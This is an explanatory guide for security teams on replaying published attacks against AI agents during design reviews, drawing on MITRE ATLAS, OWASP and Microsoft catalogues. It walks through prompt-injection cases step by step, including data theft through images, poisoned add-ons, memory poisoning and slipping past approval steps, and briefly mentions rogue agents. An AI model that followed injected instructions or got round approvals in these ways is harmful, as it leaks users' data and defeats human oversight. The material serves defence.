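# Using published attacks to review the design of AI agents

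## What it means to replay a published attack in a design review

In a design review, engineers systematically examine how a system works to find weaknesses before an attacker does. They can start from an attack that someone has carried out on another product and described publicly. They break the attack into steps and ask, at each step, whether their own system would have stopped it. They can do this entirely on paper, with a diagram of the system, an account of the attack and a few people who know the design.

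Security teams can apply the method to any software, but they have particular reason to apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, often over many steps. Researchers publish attacks on agents often. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. Anyone who builds or deploys a different agent then has to work out whether those attacks apply to it.

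### What an agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats. For example, an agent asked to file receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

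A reviewer needs to know five parts of such a system. The model reads text and chooses the next action. The text it reads is its context, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the email it has just opened and the results of its earlier actions. Tools let the model act, and without them the model in the example could read a receipt but not file it. Memory is what the system stores and puts back into the context, perhaps days later and during a different task. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation. Anthropic divides the system slightly differently, with a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model and an "environment" in which it runs. The company warns that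 attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

The best-known weakness of agents is prompt injection, in which text in the model's context makes it follow an attacker's instructions. This is possible because a language model takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the application. The model reads that line along with everything else and may obey it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the text arrives in content that the system reads, so the attacker doesn't need access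 to the system itself.

Web developers face a similar problem with SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Developers can prevent this by writing their queries so that the database always treats the field's contents as data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, since they have no internal boundary between instructions and data to enforce. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. A designer then has to plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

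Models have become much harder to fool since that post. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The design around the model still matters, because an attacker can send a lot of email for very little money and an agent may well run on an older or weaker model than Opus 5.

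### Walkthroughs, live replays and their neighbours

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, what could go wrong and what its builders do about it. People also use the phrase for a few words about the assumed attacker, such as "someone on the network", as Shostack points out in *Who Are “We”?*, but a design review needs the longer kind, with diagrams and lists. The most important lines on the diagrams are trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of a system with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the boundary between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that a system may need to treat whatever crosses it as untrusted, and check it or block it. In an agent, a stranger's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the context.

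In a walkthrough, people trace a published attack through a design on paper, without running it. A team doing a live replay runs the attack against a test copy of its own system. Both are easy to confuse with activities that security teams already practise, so an example may help. Suppose a plumbing firm has an assistant that reads every message in the office inbox, looks up jobs and sends replies. Someone publishes an attack on another company's email assistant, in which hidden instructions in a stranger's message led the assistant to forward private mail to an outside address.

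| Activity | What people do about the plumbing firm's assistant | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | List what could go wrong, from leaked customer addresses to false invoices, and decide what to do about each item | The range of dangers, including ones that no published attack has touched |
| Walkthrough | Trace the published attack on the diagram. Can a stranger's message reach the model? Can the model send mail outside the firm? Does a person approve it first? | Which steps the design would stop, and which questions nobody in the room can answer |
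| Live replay | Send the published message to a test copy with an invented mailbox | Whether that message works on that version |
| Red teaming | Attack the assistant, with permission, by any agreed route | Whether skilled attackers can get in, and how |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a bad morning on which a customer reports that a stranger has her letters. Who switches the assistant off? Who calls her back? | Whether the staff know how to respond |

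The *red team* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Its members look for their own way in, whereas the people in a walkthrough already know the route and want to find out where their design would block it. A tabletop exercise is more like a walkthrough because both consist of people talking in a room. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator presents an emergency and the participants explain what they would do. The guide reserves the word "test" for trials of the system itself. A tabletop exercise therefore examines how people respond once something has gone wrong, rather than the design that was supposed to prevent it, which is what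 a walkthrough examines.

Walkthroughs and live replays can also disagree. Suppose the plumbing firm runs the replay and the assistant ignores the message. That result covers only one wording, on one version of one model, in the runs someone tried. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* stresses that the same input to such a system can produce different outputs from one run to the next. A rephrased message might also succeed. The walkthrough would still have recorded that only the model's judgement prevents a stranger from using the firm's outgoing mail. But a walkthrough can be wrong too, because it depends on what the participants know about the system. They may all agree that the approval step blocks the attack, unaware that a colleague switched approvals off in March because customers were waiting too long for replies.

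One practical advantage of the walkthrough over every kind of live attack is that it needs no working attack text. Reviewers need to know the preconditions (what must be true of a design for each step to work), the attack's outcome, and the defence that eventually stopped it.

### Where the practice comes from

This kind of review combines two older practices in computer security. The first is threat modelling, which took shape largely at Microsoft. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote "The threats to our products" there in 1999, and Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder followed with a book in 2004. In the early form of the method, engineers drew the system and checked each element of the drawing against a list of six threats, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering with data.

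Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft in those years, later reduced the procedure to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their wording. With "What are we working on?", the team agrees on a picture of the system, using whatever style of diagram suits it. "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids jargon so that people outside security can answer. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room for accepting a risk or dropping a feature as well as fixing a bug. "Did we do a good job?" covers whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the hours.

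A published attack gives a design review a known example of what can go wrong. An early illustration of why this helps comes from *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack. They examined an imaginary system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff, and found many threats by going through its data flows one by one. But they noticed only after consulting a prepared list of known attacks that a salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice and perhaps win a trip to Hawaii as a result. The attack was old and simple, yet careful people had missed it. They warned that a threat model made without such lists is limited by what its makers happen to remember at the time. They also advised teams to research competitors' security mistakes when adding a feature those competitors already had, which is close to replaying a published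 attack in a design review.

Hernan and colleagues reported that in nearly every case their method revealed a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. They were describing their own company's method and gave no figures, and they acknowledged in the same article that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

The second habit is to organise defence around what attackers have done. In 2013 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, ran an exercise in which one team attacked a set of monitored computers and another defended them. ATT&CK project leader Adam Pennington recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* that the referees noticed the attacking team did not behave much like real intruders. When the referees asked for changes, they found they had no common language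 for describing what they wanted. So they built the exercise around scenarios from recorded attacks, which also produced a spreadsheet of attacker behaviour.

That spreadsheet grew into ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and the techniques they use to reach them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the public release, with 96 techniques, to May 2015. MITRE's researchers judged their work by how well they detected documented behaviour, which is easier to assess than whether a network is secure. Strom and colleagues distinguish adversary emulation, which imitates specific known attackers to check particular defences, from red teaming, which in their narrower use of the term proceeds without intelligence about specific attackers. A live replay is a form of emulation. They also warn against treating the catalogue as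 a checklist, since covering every technique is unrealistic. MITRE has since built ATLAS, a companion catalogue for AI systems, which Thoughtworks (2026) recommends to teams as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling.

### Why an attack on one product matters to another

A published attack on one agent can be relevant to the design of another, even after the vendor has fixed the weakness, because the weakness often lies in a choice that many designers have made independently.

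Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes one such choice. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Willison listed seventeen products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack, and GitHub's official connector for AI tools. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. Such a fix protects that product's customers, but not those using another company's agent that has the same combination and an open route, or a user who creates the combination from separate tools that are each harmless alone.

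More recently, Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reported that Elad Meged of Novee Security had broken the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make for writing and reviewing code. Each attack worked in the vendor's own code repository with the agent's default settings. In all three, one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark to take a more powerful action than the first part had allowed for. OpenAI's Codex, for example, worked in two passes that shared a workspace. An attacker who could influence the first pass could leave instructions in the workspace, and the second pass, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted. OpenAI has since split the work into isolated jobs, and the other two vendors have also patched their products.

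The Codex attack requires an outsider who can influence an early stage, a place that both this stage and a later one can reach, and a later stage that has more power and trusts what it finds there. These conditions can also occur in other agents, including ones that have nothing to do with programming. A firm whose agent first summarises incoming invoices and then pays them could check its own design for the same three conditions. The attack is more directly relevant to organisations that use the affected products. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* noted that the vendors shipped similar default configurations and that anyone running those agents in automated workflows could be exposed.

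When an agent shares a design choice with a system that was attacked, reviewers have reason to ask whether the same attack would work on it, but it may not. The invoice agent may have a person who approves each payment, or its second stage may read only a number and a date, and either could stop the attack. Reviewers can also learn little about unpublished attacks from published ones.

### What makes a design unfamiliar

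The review is harder when the design is unfamiliar, for instance because the system is new to the reviewers. Shostack contrasts a system's creators, who have the documentation, the source code and access to the people who made the decisions, with outside analysts, who must start from what they can observe. A security team reviewing an agent it has just bought, or one that another department built, is between the two, and its main risk is getting the facts wrong. Reading the documents only partly reduces that risk. Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only when it describes the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. Meged, quoted by Witts, advised companies deploying agents to "read the defaults, not the documentation."

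In other cases the reviewers know their system well, but it is very different from the one on which the attack succeeded. For example, the published report may describe a browser extension, while they run an agent that answers calls to a warehouse. They may dismiss the attack too quickly because they have no browser, even though a caller's words reach the model just as a web page would. Or they may raise an alarm over a step that their design makes impossible. Restating the attack as preconditions helps prevent these mistakes, but reviewers must judge which details of the original were essential and which were specific to the product. When an agent is both newly bought and unusual, they also have the difficulty of not yet knowing their own system well.

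A team that uses this method therefore has to decide which of the hundreds of recorded attacks to spend an afternoon on, and how to trace each one through its design so that nobody skips a step they are unsure about. It also has to decide how confident to be in a conclusion reached on paper, when to check that conclusion on the running system, what work should follow, and who is responsible for it.

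## Choosing attacks from public collections

Researchers and companies have recorded hundreds of attacks, but a team can trace perhaps two or three through its design in an afternoon. MITRE's ATLAS describes step by step how individual attacks unfolded. Microsoft and OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, each maintain a list of the ways agents fail. These lists are better for checking that a review hasn't missed a whole type of problem. Other public collections include records of software flaws, databases of incidents, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that researchers run on many models to compare them.

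### What an ATLAS record contains

MITRE uses "tactic" to mean an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in or getting data out. A technique is an action that serves one or more tactics, and its entry describes the action without tying it to a specific product. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, for example, covers any attacker who makes an agent use its tools, whether to fetch private data or to run commands. The case studies show how someone combined several techniques against a particular system.

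In case study AML.CS0021, a researcher showed that a web page could steal a user's conversation with ChatGPT. The attack relied on plugins, add-ons that OpenAI has since retired. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, divides the attack into seven steps, numbered from S00, and records each step in seven fields. For step S03, "source" holds the case study's number. "Target" holds the code for the technique used, indirect prompt injection, rather than the name of the victim. "Relationship-type" is "employs", because the case employs the technique. "Description" explains in a sentence what happened. "Tactic" gives the attacker's purpose, in this case Execution, which means getting the system to run something for the attacker. "Step-id" is S03, and "leads-to" points to S04. The file lists steps by technique code, so a reader needs these last two fields to put them in order.

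There is no field for preconditions, so reviewers have to work those out themselves. The last column below shows one way to do it.

| Step | Tactic | What happened | What must be true of a design for this to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Resource Development | The researcher wrote instructions that would make ChatGPT put the conversation into the address of an image | Nothing, since the attacker is working alone |
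| S01 | Resource Development | The researcher put them on a web page | Outsiders can write something that the agent may read |
| S02 | Initial Access | A user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page with a browsing plugin | The agent reads outside content while working for a user |
| S03 | Execution | ChatGPT followed the instructions and added the image to its reply | Outside text and private data are in the same context |
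| S04 | Exfiltration | ChatGPT loaded the image automatically, which sent the conversation to the attacker's server | The interface contacts any address in a reply without asking |
| S05 | Privilege Escalation | The browsing plugin's content triggered a second plugin, for travel booking | One tool's output can set off another tool that the user didn't ask for |
| S06 | Impact | The user lost their privacy and became open to further targeted attacks | The conversation contained something worth stealing |

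MITRE presents the steps as a single chain, but the attack doesn't need all of them. The conversation has already been stolen at S04, and S05 is a separate action that the researcher found the same text could trigger. A reviewer whose agent has only one tool might conclude that the chain breaks at S05 and stop worrying, although the theft would still succeed. It therefore makes sense to check whether each step depends on the one before it.

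The step records also have no field for the vendor's fix, so reviewers may have to look for it in the vendor's advisory or the researcher's account. Some descriptions quote the text of the attack, and a team can leave that text out of its notes.

Many ATLAS cases don't involve agents. In one, a man collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits by photographing himself in wigs to pass an identity check, and MITRE includes the case because the check used facial recognition. Each technique has a "platforms" field with values such as Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI, which helps reviewers quickly rule out such cases.

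### Maturity, releases and size

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and *realized* if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Readers can now filter techniques by maturity level on the website.

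MITRE's level for a technique describes the evidence that it has worked on some product. It doesn't measure how much damage the technique would do or how likely it is to work on the reviewer's own agent. A variant can also have a different level from the general technique. For example, MITRE rates acquiring an organisation's public AI materials as realized, but rates acquiring datasets, a variant of that technique, as only demonstrated.

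ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique), 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a copy of MITRE's data from May, lists 101 techniques. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from the training and certification company EC-Council, gives 178 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. If those numbers are about right, the number of case studies has doubled in roughly a year.

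*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS releases are now monthly. A team that repeats its review after six months will find new cases, but it can identify them only if it recorded which release it used the first time.

### How four attacks on OpenClaw became entries

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through their usual messaging apps. It launched in January 2026 and immediately became popular. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that a security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. On February 9, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, the latest of which was six days old.

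In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords and keys in the agent's configuration file, and could take full control of the agent's isolated environment by asking the agent through the chat window. In the second, researchers hid instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. They exploited a weakness in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. In the third, a single click on a link gave the attacker control of the user's whole computer. In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent that let an attacker keep sending it commands.

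MITRE calls these four attacks incidents, but researchers carried out all of them. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* is a copy of the ATLAS record of the first attack, under OpenClaw's earlier name. It lists the type as "Exercise" and the actor as Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher. A reviewer who wants to know what criminals have done needs to check the type field before relying on the word "incident".

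The investigation added seven new techniques to ATLAS. MITRE describes them as unique to OpenClaw, but also reports that every technique in the investigation had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. The second statement matters more to other teams because it means the underlying actions aren't confined to one product.

MITRE's researchers also drew the attacks as a graph to see which steps recurred. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". If that is right, a defence at one of them would stop several attacks. But four attacks on one product within ten days are weak evidence about adversaries in general, and the graph partly reflects what a few researchers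 thought of trying.

In February, MITRE listed "Still Under Investigation" instead of a mitigation for three techniques: malicious links, escape from the isolated environment to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration. Changing the agent's configuration was also one of the recurring steps.

A column of the same table explains why each technique worked on OpenClaw, and this may be the most useful part for someone with a different agent. The agent stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in one memory, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date. It needed no approval to delete files or send data out. The same agent read untrusted material and took high-privilege actions. These are effectively preconditions for the attacks, and a reviewer can check any design for them. The OpenClaw project now organizes its own threat model by ATLAS tactics.

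### Lists of failures from OWASP and Microsoft

Security programmes have commonly used OWASP's Top 10 lists as a baseline for years, and there is now a list for agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises its ten entries. In several, an attacker targets the agent itself by redirecting its goals, misusing its tools, abusing the identity and permissions it has borrowed from a user, making it run unintended code, or corrupting its memory. Others concern the agent's surroundings, such as tampered third-party components and forged messages between agents. One covers people who trust an agent too readily and approve something unsafe. The last two are cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through many connected systems, and rogue agents, which behave harmfully outside their intended scope. OWASP also publishes a longer list of agent threats and mitigations,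 which is more useful to teams that want finer categories.

A team cannot trace the entries on such a list as attacks, because they have no sequence of steps. The list is useful after the team has picked its cases. If all three are about redirected goals and none are about memory or tampered components, the team can swap one of them.

Microsoft's taxonomy serves the same purpose and has a better-documented history. For the first version, in April 2025, Microsoft catalogued failures its red team had found in the company's own agents, then refined the list with colleagues and outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an attacker changing the system's goal, from safety failures, which harm users or society and may not require an attacker. For example, an agent might serve some users worse than others without being told to. It also distinguishes failures found only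 in agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a system can act.

The second version, in June 2026, added seven categories after twelve months of red teaming on deployed agents. Two concern outside components. In supply chain compromise, a third-party add-on carries hostile instructions in plain language. The other is abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to tools. A third category covers an agent that makes false claims to another agent about its identity or permissions. A fourth covers images and screen elements that look harmless to a person but contain instructions for an agent that operates a screen. Goal hijacking means steering an agent toward a different goal while it seems to be doing its job. In session context contamination, content planted early in a long session biases later steps. The seventh category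 is disclosure, where an agent reveals its tools or approval rules, which the red team often got just by asking and which make the next attack easier.

Microsoft reports that its red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. Sometimes the agent asked for approval so often that people stopped reading the requests. In other cases the approval step didn't trigger every time, and the red team could influence whether it did. Attackers also split a harmful action into small steps that each seemed too minor to review. Several attacks began with an outside message and ended in stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involvement after the user started the agent.

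Microsoft recommends triggering approval by a fixed rule, splitting combined actions before showing them to the person, writing the request from the actual tool call rather than the agent's description of it, and requiring more scrutiny for irreversible actions. The company doesn't report the number of exercises or their success rates, so "most consistently" is hard to compare with other results. Still, reviewers have good reason to choose at least one attack that bypasses an approval step, especially if their own design relies on approval.

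NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy open for comment until December 18, includes a new index of attacks on agentic systems.

### Flaw records, incident databases and benchmarks

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives a public number to one flaw in one piece of software. Teams can use these records to check whether they are running an affected version. Microsoft counted 99 published in 2025 for MCP-related software alone. The records help less with design questions. Of the four OpenClaw attacks, MITRE gives a CVE number for only one, the single-click takeover. Another attack used control pages left open to the internet. That exposure came from how people had set up the product, and PromptRiskDB shows no linked CVE for it. A team that searched only for CVEs could easily have missed this attack, even though the same mistake is possible with almost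 any agent.

Incident databases need careful reading because "AI incident" means different things in different databases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had 289 entries by November 17, but they are attacks in which the attackers *used* AI, and the victim may have had none. A reviewer can learn from them what attackers can now do, but will rarely find a chain of attack steps to trace through an agent. The database grades evidence sensibly, with 146 entries rated as confirmed by someone with direct evidence, 110 as strong inferences and 33 as merely suspected. The AI Incident Database covers any kind of harm from AI systems, including accidents. MITRE runs a separate database to which organisations can report their own incidents.

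Among these sources, only benchmarks routinely include failed attacks. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, gives an agent ordinary jobs such as handling email or making bank payments and hides hostile instructions in the data the agent's tools return. It measures both whether the agent does the job and whether the attack succeeds. ART (Agent Red Teaming) consists of successful attacks from a public competition in 2025 in which people attacked agents from many companies. The useful part of a benchmark for a walkthrough is its scenarios, which describe what the agent could read, what it could do and what the attacker wanted. The scores apply only to the models tested, and finding out how well an attack works on another model requires live testing.

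Security teams will get most from ATLAS, CVE records and benchmarks, because these deal with attackers and the flaws they exploit. A safety team also wants to know what an agent might do with no attacker present, so it will get more from the safety half of Microsoft's taxonomy, OWASP's entries on cascading failures and rogue agents, and incident databases that include accidents. The two teams can often use the same case. For example, one agent might delete a customer's files because it followed instructions on a web page, and another because it misunderstood a request, but both may have lacked an approval step before deletion.

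### What the collections leave out

Researchers attack popular systems. OpenClaw had four ATLAS case studies within weeks of its launch, while an agent that a warehouse company built for its own phone line may never have any. If no attacks on such an agent have been published, then either nobody outside the company has looked for them or nobody has written up what they found.

Much of the research also comes from companies that sell security products. Zenity, one such company, worked with MITRE on the first group of agent techniques in ATLAS, and HiddenLayer supplied one of the OpenClaw cases. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen companies, five of them banks, for contributing to the latest phase of work. These companies know a great deal about attacks, but they have more reason to write about problems that their products address or that worry people in their own sector.

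The collections are also not independent of one another. ATLAS grew out of a 2020 project by Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations. Pete Bryan, who led the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list. When all three collections give prominence to memory poisoning, their agreement does not amount to three separate confirmations, because some of the same people were involved in all of them.

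Reports of failed attacks are rare outside benchmarks. Few researchers publish their unsuccessful attempts, and companies rarely announce that a defence worked. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". Reviewers therefore can't use a catalogue to estimate how often an attack succeeds, and they learn less from it about which defences work.

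Some attack data is private for good reason. The ART organisers did not publish their full set of attacks, since publishing them would help attackers, and developers could train their models to resist those particular texts. Microsoft describes patterns from its red teaming without the cases behind them. Missing details matter less for a walkthrough than for a live replay, but sometimes even the preconditions are missing.

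Academic papers partly make up for the commercial slant but have gaps of their own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes. Many papers cover immediate attacks on the model or its tools. Only 9 of 144 classifications fell among the slow threats to groups of agents, third-party components and governance, where Chu places the most severe dangers. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that build up across sessions. Chu did all the sorting alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one, which would hardly change the overall pattern. The search mostly excluded vendor advisories, conference talks and red-team reports, so a reviewer who reads both the papers and ATLAS will see more than one who relies on either alone.

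### A procedure for choosing

The team first writes three short lists, which can be incomplete at this stage: what the agent reads, which tools it has, and what it may do without asking anyone. The team then looks for cases whose preconditions appear on the lists, paying little attention to the names of the attacks. Chu points out that a label such as "adversarial input" can cover attacks that target quite different parts of a system and need different defences, so matching by label can lead a team to the wrong case.

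Among the matches, a case that describes every step of the attack is more useful than one with only a dramatic headline, because reviewers can check whether their design has a defence at each step. If they know only the outcome, they have to guess how the attacker reached it, and they tend to guess a route they have already blocked. A case that the vendor has fixed is even more useful, provided someone has explained the fix.

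A team that follows those rules strictly will pick well-documented attacks with moderate consequences. It should therefore reserve a place for a case that would be very damaging but has weak evidence. A filter set to "realized" would remove any attack that only researchers have carried out, even though attackers can read the same research.

Suppose the plumbing firm from the earlier example chooses attacks this way. Its assistant reads every message in the inbox, searches old mail, looks up jobs, and sends replies without approval. Someone spends a morning reading cases in ATLAS and brings five to the team.

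| ATLAS case | How it compares with the firm's assistant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0024: researchers email an AI assistant a message that it stores, retrieves later and obeys, leaking personal details | Same input, same tool and a similar store of old mail. Seven steps. Only an experiment, but the message was built to copy itself, so it could reach the firm's customers | Chosen, as the high-impact case |
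| AML.CS0048: OpenClaw control pages open to the internet | The supplier runs a control page for the assistant, and nobody knows who can reach it | Chosen |
| AML.CS0049: poisoned OpenClaw skill | The supplier offers add-ons, and the office manager has installed two | Chosen |
| AML.CS0021: ChatGPT conversation stolen through an image | The assistant has no browser, and it can already email strangers directly, so an attacker wouldn't need the image | Left out |
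| AML.CS0017: benefit fraud with wigs | The assistant doesn't check anyone's identity | Left out |

The team then compares its choices with OWASP's ten entries and finds that none of them covers people who trust the agent too readily. If there is no suitable published case, the team can use the questions Microsoft suggests for its own taxonomy, which are whether a category of failure could occur in this system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. At the plumbing firm, someone might ask what would happen if the assistant told the bookkeeper that a supplier had changed its bank account.

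The cases left out also belong in the notes, with the reason for each and the ATLAS release the team used. "We ran out of time" is a good reason, and more useful to whoever plans the next review than a vague "not relevant". Some reasons may also stop applying. If the supplier gives the assistant a browser next spring, the firm can go back to every case it set aside because the assistant didn't have one.

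## Mapping an agent design the reviewers have not seen before

To trace an attack through an agent's design, reviewers need more than the three short lists that help them choose attacks. They also need a map showing how a stranger's words reach the model, what the model can then do, and whether anything along the way would stop the attack. The map can be as simple as a whiteboard drawing with a table beside it.

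### What goes on the map

When teams map an agent design, they usually leave out some of the content that the agent reads. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) lists five places besides the user's message where an attacker can leave text: uploaded documents, files indexed for search, stored memories, the results that tools return, and tool definitions. Tool definitions, which the model reads to decide when and how to use a tool, are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to review changes to them as strictly as changes to the agent's standing instructions.

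The map needs to list each tool's name and the account the tool uses. The security firm Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents and reported that the agents automatically used the user's logins (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). A tool that fetches web pages could therefore also fetch the user's private pages.

Reviewers record who can write to the agent's memory, including anyone who could get the agent to write on their behalf. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that stored its conversations, so one successful injection could influence every later session.

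The map should show when each approval point doesn't apply. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default but can run without it when an event triggers them in the background.

Exits, the routes by which data can leave, can be indirect. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened these messages, images in them could leak data, as in the ChatGPT plugin case. The data could include links for downloading the user's files. A team that listed only mail to outside addresses would have missed this exit.

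The plumbing firm's first attempt might look like this:

| Part of the map | What the team knows | What it still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Customers' emails, job records, the supplier's instructions, descriptions of two add-ons | Do notes from the website's booking form end up in the job records? |
| Tools | Search mail, look up jobs, send replies | What else can the add-ons do? |
| Memory | Old mail, and "preferences" that the assistant saves | Could a customer's email cause it to save one? |
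| Credentials | The office manager's account | Does that account also open the payroll folder? |
| Approvals | None for replies | Does anything else need approval, and who gives it? |
| Exits | Replies, and requests to the add-ons' servers | Can the supplier's staff read the logs? |

### When the documents are missing or wrong

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were worst for safety, where a reviewer most needs answers, with 135 of 240 entries empty. Only nine agents had documentation of sandboxing, which means running an agent in an enclosed environment to limit what it can damage. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and received substantive comments on only four agents.

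Reviewers can't safely fill these gaps by assuming that a product works like others of its type. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found wide differences in how the agents could reach web content.

The next step is to question the builders, who may work for more than one company. In many business products, one firm supplies the platform and its customer decides what the agent does on it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the supplier can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. The plumbing firm would have to question both its supplier and its own office manager.

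Microsoft lists what to find out, including how the system assembles the model's context, which outside sources it trusts, whether the agent acts on its own initiative, and how the system enforces human approval. Builders can answer more reliably if they look at a real case. Useful requests and questions include:

- Show us everything the model received when it handled one message last Tuesday.
- Who can change each part of that text?
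- Which account did each tool use, and what else can that account open?
- If the agent tried to skip the approval, what would stop it?
- What has changed since launch that isn't in the documents?

Reviewers should ask whether the agent can skip approval, because builders may describe an instruction to the model as if it were enforced by code. If the only safeguard is a sentence telling the model to ask first, an attacker who can steer the model can also get it to skip asking. Code that refuses to run the tool without approval is a much stronger safeguard. If nobody knows whether approval can be skipped, the team should mark that point on the map as unknown and write down who will find out.

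### Why the style of drawing matters

Reviewers tend to find the problems that their method has a category or symbol for. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three published methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Their diagram of the system contained 10 processes (three using language models), 7 data stores and 27 data flows. One method had no category for prompt injection and missed it, although the system reads strangers' attachments. All three methods missed supply-chain problems and the danger of giving the model too much freedom to act. The methods had no symbols for third-party components such as software libraries, which helps explain why they missed the supply-chain problems. The study covered a single system, and the researchers decided for themselves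 which findings counted towards which category.

The three approaches below are different from the ones in that study, but each also leaves something out.

### Trust zones and data paths

Trail of Bits calls its method TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). Reviewers list the system's components and draw a trust boundary wherever a security control limits, or should limit, a connection. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. The reviewers then pair each important connection with the people who could misuse it, such as outside attackers or staff. They also talk at length with the builders to uncover unwritten assumptions.

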